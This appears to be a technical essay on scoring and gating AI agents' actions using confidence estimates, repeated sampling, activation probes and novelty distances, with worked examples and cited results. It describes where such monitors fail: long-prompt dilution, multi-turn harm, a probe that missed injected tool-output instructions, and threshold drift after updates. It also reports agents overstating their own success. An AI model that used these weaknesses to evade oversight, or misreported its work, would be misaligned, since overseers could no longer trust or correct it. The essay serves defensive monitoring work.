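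A stricter threshold doesn't eliminate the errors. If only the most certain tenth of requests run, accuracy on the four answerable tasks combined reaches 97%. About one in 33 of the calls that run is still wrong, and the other 90% of requests need review. That error rate might be acceptable for database queries, but not for deletions.

The score is even less useful to an operator who can tolerate only a 1% false alarm rate. If the scores of good and bad calls follow the two equally wide bell curves assumed earlier for the review budget, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 catches about 9% of bad calls at that rate. Such a score is more useful for choosing which calls get a second automatic check than which ones a person must read.

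Ye and colleagues point out that simple recalibration wouldn't help, because it keeps the calls in the same order. Their models were small, and errors might be ranked better or worse with larger ones.

### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

Providers of the strongest models often don't disclose token probabilities, which rules out likelihood scores. An operator can still send the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. In the function-calling test, counting syntax-tree groups without probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.74 on the answerable tasks, so an operator without access to probabilities may not lose much accuracy but does need the extra samples.

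Mouzouni (2026) builds a guarantee on such counts in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*. The procedure runs each test question through the model ten times, groups the answers and ranks the groups by size. A person then checks the top answer on 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of questions where the top answer was right, divided by one more than the number checked. The level was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics and 66.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

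This number certifies a model on a kind of task, so it can help an operator decide whether to deploy the model, but it doesn't identify which of the next hundred calls will be wrong. A gate would have to sample again for every action and use the agreement among the samples as its score. For this reason, Mouzouni treats the sampling as a one-time evaluation step, and tested only single questions.

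Early stopping makes repeated sampling cheaper. Mouzouni stops sampling once the leading answer is far enough ahead, and reports that this cut the average number of samples from 20 to about 10 on five benchmarks, with almost no change in coverage. The estimated cost for GPT-4.1 fell by only a quarter, from $168 to $125.

But the published stopping rule can't have produced that saving. With the 5% error allowance used in the experiments, it requires a lead of more than √(2 ln(40Ck²)/k) after k samples, where C is the number of distinct answers. After ten identical answers, the required lead is 129 percentage points, but the maximum is 100. Even unanimous answers don't satisfy the rule until the twentieth sample. The experiments presumably used a looser rule, in which case the 95% guarantee may not cover them. A saving of about half is still plausible, because an answer with 11 votes already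 has a majority of 20, and stopping there saves up to 45%.

More samples can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a larger sample makes the majority vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. Using the majority answer from 20 samples instead of a single answer cut GPT-4.1's error rate from 6.4% to 4.6% on the mathematics questions, but only from 21.2% to 20.0% on MMLU.

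*Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which one agent delegates research to others. In one example, a research agent wrongly named Andrew Mellon as the founder of the University of Pittsburgh. Its sampled answers agreed enough to keep semantic entropy at 1.01, below the alarm threshold of 1.1, and the coordinating agent built its final answer on the mistake.

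Repeated sampling and token probabilities can also be combined. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) had small open models write each function call two to five times, then trained a classifier to replace doubtful calls with "I don't know". The score was the number of right calls minus the number of wrong calls, divided by the total number of requests, including abstentions. For a Llama model on APIGen, a set of synthetic function-calling requests, the score was 0.34 with no filter and 0.45 with a filter that compared only the text of the repeated calls. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.53, and adding the model's internal activations raised it to 0.54. On simple Python requests, however, the text-only filter lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.69.

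### Asking the model how confident it is

Stated confidence takes only one extra question to get, but it is usually too high. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold set on easy tasks would therefore let through too many errors on hard ones.

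The gap is large for agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed completed attempts at coding tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In an ordinary review, the reviewing agent gave 72% of failed attempts an estimated chance of success of at least 70%. A prompt that told it to look for faults reduced that share to 45%.

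Inflated confidence scores can still rank actions usefully. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds this for three prompting methods, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. But the ranking isn't dependable, since Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

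Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter agent for stating confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the trained agent's confidence predicted earlier which tasks it would fail, and its success rate didn't drop. The confidence didn't become better at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An operator could therefore use such a score to route hard tasks to a stronger model, but a gate has to detect when a particular attempt is going wrong.

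### From one call to a whole task

An agent's task contains many calls, and a poor way of combining their scores can ruin a method. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested how well different scores predicted whether a completed run had succeeded. It used five models and four sets of multi-step tasks: one from the Berkeley leaderboard and three simulated customer-service jobs for a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. For each kind of score, the table takes the best AUROC for each model and task set, then averages these results. The averages are all optimistic because the best variant was chosen after the results were known.

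| Kind of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | none | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Model's judgement of its own run | one model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between the actions taken | three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between final messages | three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| A second model's judgement of whether runs agree | three more runs and three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

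Token probabilities were the least stable. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging the probability of each action over the run gave an AUROC of 0.725. Using only the first action's probability gave 0.228, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Of the 240 combinations of score, averaging rule, model and task set, 91 fell below 0.5. An operator therefore can't copy a rule that worked elsewhere without testing it on the same model and the same kind of task.

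Asking the model to judge its own run, a method called P(True), did almost as well as comparing four runs and took far less computation. P(True) was unreliable on the airline tasks, where it ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 depending on the model.

Two other measurements suggest why a score from a single step is a weak predictor of failure. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) tracked the entropy of each tool-call decision in runs on GAIA. At the first step, entropy averaged 0.029 in successful runs and 0.057 in failed ones, and it stayed high in the failed runs until the end. These are averages over hundreds or thousands of runs, and individual runs may overlap too much for a threshold to separate successes from failures. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that entropy at the last step predicted failure with an AUROC from 0.42 to 0.86 across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A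 score at the last step also comes too late to stop a harmful earlier action.

Comparing complete runs has the same problem, because three additional runs are harmless in a simulator that resets but could make three more bookings on a live airline system. A gate can only resample the next action, without executing it. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* tested this on the airline tasks by holding the conversation fixed and having GPT-4o-mini propose its next action several times. Agreement between the proposals predicted the task's outcome with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

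## Probes on a model's internal activations

Probes avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling. The model has already computed its activations by the time it finishes writing a command, so a probe adds only a small amount of arithmetic. Probes can also use more of the model's computation than token probabilities, which come only from its last step.

### Building a probe for tool calls

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer gives every token an activation vector x, a list of several thousand numbers. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, used these vectors to predict whether a tool call was wrong. Their procedure is a typical one:

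1. They had each of 18 open-weight models answer 750 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A checking program labelled each call right or wrong.
2. They saved the activation vector of the last token in each call, at every fifth layer. By the last token, the model has processed both the request and the whole call.
3. For each layer, they fitted a logistic regression to 70% of the calls.
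4. They tested it on the other 30%.

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the activations, s = w·x + b, and turns this score into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose x has only two numbers, 2 and −1, and training has produced the weights 0.8 and 0.5 and the constant b = −0.6. Then s = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.5 and p = 0.62. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

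where y is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one. This loss is large when the probe gives a wrong call a low p or a right call a high one. A penalty on large weights keeps the probe from memorising its few hundred examples.

Most of the probes had an AUROC above 0.80. They worked best in the middle and late layers, and probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion. In the test by Ye and colleagues, summed token probabilities scored between 0.76 and 0.80 on the same leaderboard, but the two studies used different models and mixes of requests, so this is weak evidence that probes are better. The samples were also small because Yeats and colleagues analysed only models that got more than 80% of calls right, which left fewer than 150 wrong calls per model and fewer than 45 in the test split.

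Probes trained on some types of error could detect other types, with an AUROC above 0.75 for many models. This matters most for calls with a valid format but the wrong value, such as deleting `test-2` when the user meant `test-1`, because a format check can't catch them.

Probes have also done well on factual questions. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on GPT-4o's activations to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The probes clearly beat asking the model whether its answer was correct. The test left out every question that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which probably made the test easier. The probes worked best on activations from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

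A more complicated classifier doesn't necessarily help. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared linear probes with two-layer neural networks for predicting correct answers and found no difference in performance.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

The last token is a sensible choice for a short command. In a long document or a long agent history, the important passage may be thousands of tokens earlier, so many probes score every token and combine the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several ways of doing this at Google DeepMind. For n tokens with scores s₁ … sₙ, the main ones are:

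- Mean: S = (1/n) Σ sⱼ
- Moving average: mⱼ = α sⱼ + (1 − α) mⱼ₋₁, starting from m₀ = 0, and S is the largest mⱼ
- Attention: S = Σ aⱼ sⱼ / Σ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) and q is a second learned vector, so the probe learns which tokens to weight heavily
- Rolling maximum: compute the attention formula separately for every run of k neighbouring tokens, and S is the largest result

The Google team set α to 0.5 and k to 10. Their attention probes also passed each activation through a small neural network first and added up several sets of weights.

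In this invented example, harmless tokens score −1 each, and a ten-token instruction to wipe the backups scores +4 per token. The gate flags any text with a combined score above 0. The attention probe gives the bad tokens 20 times the weight of the others, while the rolling maximum weights all tokens equally. The last column shows a harmless 1,000-token text in which one token happens to score +5, and the attention probe also gives that token 20 times the weight of the others.

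| Method | Bad passage in 20 tokens | In 1,000 tokens | In 100,000 tokens | Harmless text, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Moving average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Attention | 3.8 | −0.16 | −0.99 | −0.88 |
| Rolling maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.4 |

The mean catches the instruction in the short text but misses it in the longer ones, because hundreds of harmless tokens outweigh ten bad ones. Attention works on longer texts than the mean does, but it still fails when there are 990 harmless tokens, which outweigh ten bad ones that count 20 times each. The moving average finds the passage at any length but also flags the harmless text, because a single high score raises the average above 0. The rolling maximum needs several high scores close together. It gets all four cases right here, but if it also gave the stray token 20 times the normal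 weight, that token's window would score 3.1 and the gate would flag the harmless text.

### Google's results on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly ordinary code. For comparison, they also had Gemini models classify the same prompts.

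| Classifier | Harmful requests missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Harmful requests missed, short prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 2.38% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.76% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 2.53% |
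| Rolling-maximum attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 3.53% |
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 6.18% |
| Moving-average linear probe | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 8.63% |

The last column is a weighted average over all the test sets, so it isn't the share of prompts a classifier got wrong. When choosing thresholds, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request.

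The results follow the same pattern as the invented example. The mean linear probe missed 99% of harmful requests in long prompts, but only 14% in short ones. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% in long prompts. The moving average caught nearly all the harmful requests in long prompts but raised false alarms on more than one in eight harmless long prompts. The rolling-maximum probe, which the team selected for further experiments, missed 3% and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

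Training on long prompts also fixed the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the saved activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The better designs achieved similar results after training only on short prompts. One came from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The differences among the best new designs weren't statistically significant.

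The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Flash and Pro have slightly lower errors in the results table, although the paper's text ranks one probe above all the language models. The saving may well justify a small loss of accuracy in a check that runs on everything.

However, the selected probe raised too many false alarms for its flags to go straight to people. Its false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts was 0.7%, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Google's solution is to pass uncertain cases to a language model. The probe also missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash. This is a concern for agents, whose tasks also develop over many steps. These probes classified only what users wrote, so a team that wanted to gate an agent's commands would have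 to train a probe on commands and test it again.

### Harm, mistakes, doubt and failure

The Gemini probes estimate whether a request is harmful, while Yeats and colleagues' probes estimate whether a tool call is mistaken. They use the same arithmetic and differ only in their labels. If an agent deletes the wrong test volume, it has made a mistake, but the command doesn't look malicious, so a harm probe would probably not flag it.

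A probe can also learn to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) computed it from ten sampled answers to each training question. They labeled each question as high or low entropy and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the activations for a single answer. The method needs repeated sampling only during training, and it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

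On question types that appeared in training, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new question types, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than drawing ten answers. The models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the size of the advantage may differ for current models.

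The probes could also predict semantic entropy from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A gate could then send a request with high predicted entropy elsewhere without waiting for a command. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss the mistakes that a model makes consistently. Semantic entropy itself scored only 0.72 to 0.74 on tool calls in the test by Ye and colleagues, and a probe that predicts it probably won't do much better.

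**Task failure.** For robots, labeling a whole attempt may be easier than labeling each movement. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu and colleagues trained failure detectors on the last-layer activations of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The only label was whether the attempt succeeded, so nobody had to mark when a failed attempt went wrong.

One version of the detector is a small neural network g that takes the activation vector e at each step and adds the result to a running total:

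sₜ = Σ σ(g(e_τ)), summed over the steps τ = 1 … t

Here σ is the same function that turned s into p above, so each step adds between 0 and 1. If five steps add 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the total rises from 0.1 to 2.6. Training pushes the total up in failed attempts and down in successful ones. The threshold has to change with time because the total can only rise during an attempt, so a long successful attempt could eventually exceed a fixed threshold. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

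Averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator, the first version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.78 on tasks absent from its training data. The best measure of variation among ten sampled actions scored 0.71, and the best distance score had an AUROC of 0.74. On two of the four combinations, however, a method that sampled ten actions did slightly better than either version of the detector.

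The difference in running time is much clearer. *SAFE* added less than a millisecond, under 1% of the time the robot model needed to choose its actions. Sampling ten actions instead of one made one robot model take 1.52 times as long and another 2.21 times, even with parallel sampling on an Nvidia RTX 3090. A robot could therefore check the failure score before every new action chunk. The score estimates whether the whole attempt is going wrong, so a high value can trigger a stop or a request for help, but it doesn't mean that the next movement is the mistake.

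### From a risk score to a confidence

A probe's output looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but 0.9 from a harm probe doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm. Teams often train on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and harmful actions are much rarer in use. If the two classes otherwise look the same in training and in use, the correction is

odds in use = odds from the probe × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in training)

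A probe score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an action is harmful. Those odds assume that harmful and harmless actions are equally common, as they are in balanced training data. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful in use, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The correction doesn't change how the actions rank, but a rule that blocks anything above 50% would block this action using the raw score and allow it using the corrected one.

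A probe's design also affects its calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's final answer would be correct. Attention probes ranked the answers well but were consistently overconfident. Probes that used the covariance of the activations (how they vary together) ranked the answers equally well and were much better calibrated.

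A probe can rank cases well and still be useless at the threshold an operator needs. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicted whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in the tool output it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Two thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data.

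Each case in this test consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and one alarm was enough to flag the case. This is a harder standard than scoring attempts separately, but it resembles a gate that checks every action in a task. If the gate falsely flags 5% of good actions and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 40% of harmless ten-action tasks and 64% of harmless 20-action tasks. The result for the 38 cases is tentative because Gao had planned for at least 40. On two other tests, where the monitors also used the text, they caught 64% and 72% of the bad cases at the 5% threshold.

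### Running a thousand probes at once

An operator may want separate probes for wrong arguments, leaked personal data, destructive commands and many other problems. One linear probe takes almost no computation, but many probes that use every layer and token can take up memory and slow the server.

*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduced this load by turning each probe into a small logical rule. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. *GATEWATCH* records whether a feature appears in the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice, and combines a few of these yes-or-no values with operations such as AND and OR. For example, its rule for routing office support tickets checks whether either of two features is present.

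GateWatch's rules used 3.8 features on average and had a mean accuracy of 80.5% on 24 text-classification tasks. A probe using all 16,384 features of one layer reached 81.7%, and the best ordinary activation probes reached 83.8%. The comparison gave GateWatch an advantage, because its rules could use all layers and tokens while the probes used only the last token at layer 20. When the rules were limited to that token and layer, their accuracy fell to 74.0%.

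Spanioli and David then ran 1,000 probes together on Gemma-2-9B, using one A100 GPU. The server kept 97–98% of its normal throughput (the amount of text processed per second) and 99.8% of the memory available for storing the intermediate results of ongoing requests. Small neural-network probes and full sparse-autoencoder probes that read every layer and token cut throughput to 66–81% and this memory to 68–72%. Ordinary logistic regression kept 95–96% of throughput when the server streamed its inputs in the same way, so most of the advantage over the slower probes seems to come from the software and the simple arithmetic, and much less from the logical rules.

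Many of the 1,000 probes were synthetic, so the serving test measured only speed. The accuracy results came from fixed sets of text, not live agents. The rules beat the full sparse-autoencoder probes by 2.6 percentage points on tasks such as spam detection, where the presence of certain concepts largely determines the answer, but trailed them by 5.6 points on tasks that required comparing sentences or ideas. This weakness matters for gates, because checking whether a command matches the user's request is that kind of comparison.

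Linear probes have a related limitation. Suppose z₁ is +1 when the user asks for a change to the production system and −1 when the user asks for a change to the test system. Let z₂ be +1 when the command would change the production system and −1 when it would change the test system. The command is wrong when z₁ and z₂ differ. No weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ can separate the two wrong combinations from the two right ones, but the product z₁z₂ does, because it is −1 when the command is wrong and +1 when it is right.

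Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added such products to a linear probe. Their truncated polynomial classifier starts with the ordinary linear score for a prompt's average activation vector z, then adds terms of higher degree:

Sₙ = b + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to n and r from 1 to 64

The researchers trained the vectors uₖᵣ and the weights λₖᵣ one degree at a time, keeping the earlier terms fixed, so the classifier still works if it stops early. With a confidence limit of 0.1, for example, it stops as soon as p is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise computes the next degree.

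On a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the fifth-degree version improved only slightly on linear probes, which had F1 scores between 83% and 88%. It raised the score by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points, depending on the model. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. Stopping early often gave almost the same accuracy as the full polynomial, while using only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe.

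Stopping early saves too little computation to matter much for a single probe on a large model. Computing all five degrees takes about 257 times as much arithmetic as a linear probe, but with vectors of 8,192 numbers, that is about 4 million operations, or 0.003% of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one token. The saving could matter to an operator running a thousand such probes. The method also averages the activations over the whole prompt before scoring them, so it could miss a short bad passage in a long text, as Google's mean probe did.

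### Labels, access and model updates

The run-time figures leave out the work of collecting labels. The real-robot test of SAFE used recordings of 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, 780 attempts in all. At one minute per attempt, that would take 13 hours of robot time, plus the time to reset the scene. Failures take longer to collect when they are rare. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 300 attempts to produce 30 failures.

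Dangerous agent actions may be very rare. If 100 in a million actions are bad, an operator who labelled a random sample of 10,000 would expect to find one. Teams therefore tend to rely on benchmarks or invented cases, which may not resemble the errors in real use. Tillman and Mossing found that adding the monitoring question to the prompt made probes much better when labels were scarce. This requires another pass through the model, which reduces the probes' speed advantage.

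Setting a threshold takes more data. The method Gao uses requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. One of Gao's tests had only 23, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% limit.

The operator also needs access to the model's activations, which companies that rent out models over the internet don't normally provide. Even with open weights, the serving software may not expose every layer. When Yeats and colleagues ran their experiment, the serving program vLLM exposed only the last layer, so they ran every request and finished call through a second copy of the model to get the others. In a live gate, this second pass could cancel out the computation saved by using a probe. For the 20,000-token prompt in the earlier example, it takes 400 times as many operations as writing the command.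 Spanioli and David avoided the second pass by modifying vLLM to compute their features while the model ran.

Updating a model can make a probe less accurate, because the probe was trained on the old model's activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, changed the models in 12 ways and retested the probes without retraining them. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43–54%. Probes for personal information were the most affected, while probes for unsafe requests that a model should refuse were fairly stable.

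Retraining recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still present in a slightly different form. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same text through the old and new models and learns a mapping between their activations. This fixed all 111 stale probes that needed repair, though Duan used a lenient criterion that counted a probe as fixed if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC.

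A model update can also raise a probe's false alarm rate with little or no change in AUROC. If the update raises every score by the same amount, the order of the actions stays the same, but many more harmless ones cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to give a 1% false alarm rate and then updated the models. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18 comparisons, but the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of them and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which for a million harmless actions would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

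Duan's type of repair didn't solve this problem. With one version of the mapping, the false alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. Shire and Kim got better results by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. This simpler fix brought the average false alarm rate to within 4% of its target and needed no new labels. It doesn't measure how many bad actions the probe now misses, so an operator would also have to keep a labelled set of bad actions and score them again after every update.

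## Nearest-neighbour, kernel and novelty scores

Distance and novelty scores need only examples of the model doing well, unlike a probe trained to detect mistakes. The operator runs the model on known good cases and saves its activations. The score for a new input is the distance between its activations and the saved ones. All these scores rely on the assumption that the model makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs.

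### Four distances on eight points

Real activation vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose the saved cases form a left cluster at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a right cluster at (8, 0), (9, 0), (8, 1) and (9, 1). A new input at (1, 0.5) lies inside the left cluster, one at (1, 3) lies above it, and one at (4.5, 0.5) lies between the clusters.

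The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from an input to the k closest saved points. With k = 2, the input (1, 3) is 2 away from (1, 1) and 2.24 away from (0, 1), so its score is 2.12.

Cluster distance replaces each cluster with its average, here (0.5, 0.5) and (8.5, 0.5), and measures the distance to the nearest one.

Mahalanobis distance compares the input with the overall average μ and adjusts for the spread of the data:

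D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In this example they vary independently, so the formula divides each squared difference by the variance in that direction (16.25 horizontally and 0.25 vertically). For (1, 3) this gives √(3.5²/16.25 + 2.5²/0.25) = 5.07.

Kernel density places a smooth bump of width h on each of the n saved points xᵢ and averages their heights at the new input:

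p(x) = (1/n) Σ exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h² )

A low density means an unfamiliar input, so the score is −ln p.

| Score | Inside a cluster (1, 0.5) | Above it (1, 3) | In the gap (4.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 3.54 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 0.50 | 2.55 | 4.00 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.87 | 5.07 | 0 |
| Kernel density, h = 1 | 1.04 | 3.53 | 6.93 |

Mahalanobis distance gives the gap a score of 0 because, as noted earlier, it stores only a single average. It rates (1, 3) as very unusual because the saved points hardly vary vertically. Using a separate average and covariance for each cluster would fix the gap's score.

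Kernel density can make the same mistake if the bumps are too wide. With a width of h = 4, the density is 0.60 in the gap and 0.58 inside the cluster, so the gap looks slightly more familiar. If h is too small, almost every new input looks strange. The operator therefore has to tune h on good cases that aren't among the saved ones.

### Gaussian processes and learned novelty scores

A Gaussian process makes predictions from saved examples, and its uncertainty grows with distance from them. With a similarity function k, its variance at a new input is

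σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here kₓ lists the similarities between x and each saved point, K holds the similarities among the saved points, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance. With one saved point, no noise, and a similarity of exp(−distance²/2), the variance is 0 at the saved point, 0.63 at distance 1, and almost 1 at distance 3.

Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n examples takes on the order of n³ operations, or 10¹⁵ for 100,000 examples. A Gaussian-process layer at the end of a neural network avoids this by approximating the similarities between examples with a fixed number of random features, but it usually requires retraining at least part of the model. Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's activations is a simpler alternative. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-FAIL* that this distance is closely related to the last-layer Laplace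 approximation, which estimates uncertainty about the weights of a network's final layer.

Other methods train a separate network to recognise familiar inputs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced one called logpZO as part of FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robots. It works as follows:

1. Take an observation O from a successful run (encoded camera images and the robot's joint positions) and a vector Z of random noise.
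2. Mix them to get O + s(Z − O), where s is between 0 and 1.
3. Train a network f to predict the direction from observation to noise, Z − O, from the mixture and s.
4. At run time, compute O + f(O, 0) for the new observation and use its squared length as the score.

Xu and colleagues say that a familiar observation should turn into something like ordinary random noise, while an unfamiliar one should give a longer vector. But with the single step in their procedure, a familiar observation should end up near zero, because the noise averages zero and is independent of O, which makes −O the best prediction at s = 0. The score is still useful because it measures how far the network's prediction is from −O on unfamiliar input.

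Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor network f is trained to reproduce g's output on good cases, and the score is the remaining error, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. The predictor matches the target well only on inputs like those in its training data, so a large error suggests that an input is new.

### How the cost grows with the data

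As in the earlier comparison, the table uses n = 100,000 saved vectors, each with d = 4,096 numbers of 16 bits. The Gaussian-process layer has D = 1,024 random features.

| Score | What the gate stores | Operations per check | Does the cost of a check grow with n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | all vectors, 0.8 GB | 2nd = 0.8 billion | in proportion |
| Kernel density | all vectors, 0.8 GB | slightly more than 0.8 billion | in proportion |
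| Exact Gaussian process | all vectors and an n × n matrix, 21 GB | 2nd + 2n² = 21 billion | with the square |
| Gaussian-process layer | two matrices, 10 MB | 2Dd + 2D² = 10 million | no |
| 64 cluster centres | 64 vectors, 0.5 MB | 0.5 million | no |
| Mahalanobis | average and a d × d matrix, 34 MB | 2d² = 34 million | no |
| logpZO | one network | one forward pass | no |
| Random network distillation | two networks, about 80 MB | about 80 million | no |

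The last row uses the network sizes from FIPER, a robot failure predictor described below. For logpZO, Xu and colleagues used a network a quarter the size of the robot policy in simulation and one the same size as the policy on real robots. More training data makes both methods slower to train, but not slower to run.

When there is little data, learned scores don't necessarily need less compute than a nearest-neighbour search. Fifty robot runs of about 47 steps give 2,350 vectors. If each vector has 128 numbers, comparing a new input with all of them takes 0.6 million operations, about 1% of what FIPER's two networks need.

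Approximate search reduces the work on larger collections. An operator could sort the 100,000 vectors into 300 groups, compare each new input with the 300 group averages, and search only the five closest groups. That takes about 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. The search sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour, which can only make an input look less familiar than it is. The operator can allow for this error by using the same approximate search to set the threshold.

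Approximate search still keeps every vector in memory. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory, and keeping a random tenth of the vectors cuts both memory and search time tenfold. However, random sampling may drop unusual but harmless cases, so similar cases could cause false alarms later.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, measured these savings on a network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. Their score counted how many of the 15 nearest training images had a different label from the proposed one. They stored 19,180 vectors of 128 numbers in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two so that a search can skip most of it. (This works less well with thousands of dimensions, where a search usually has to visit most of the tree.)

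| Method | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Network's output confidence | 7.0 ms | 40.7 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, activations | 6.9 ms | 71.5 MB |
| One average per sign, activations | 7.2 ms | 40.7 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, raw pixels | 81.1 ms | 836.2 MB |

The search through activations added no measurable time, but searching for the nearest example of each of the 43 signs separately took 30 milliseconds and used 1.4 GB.

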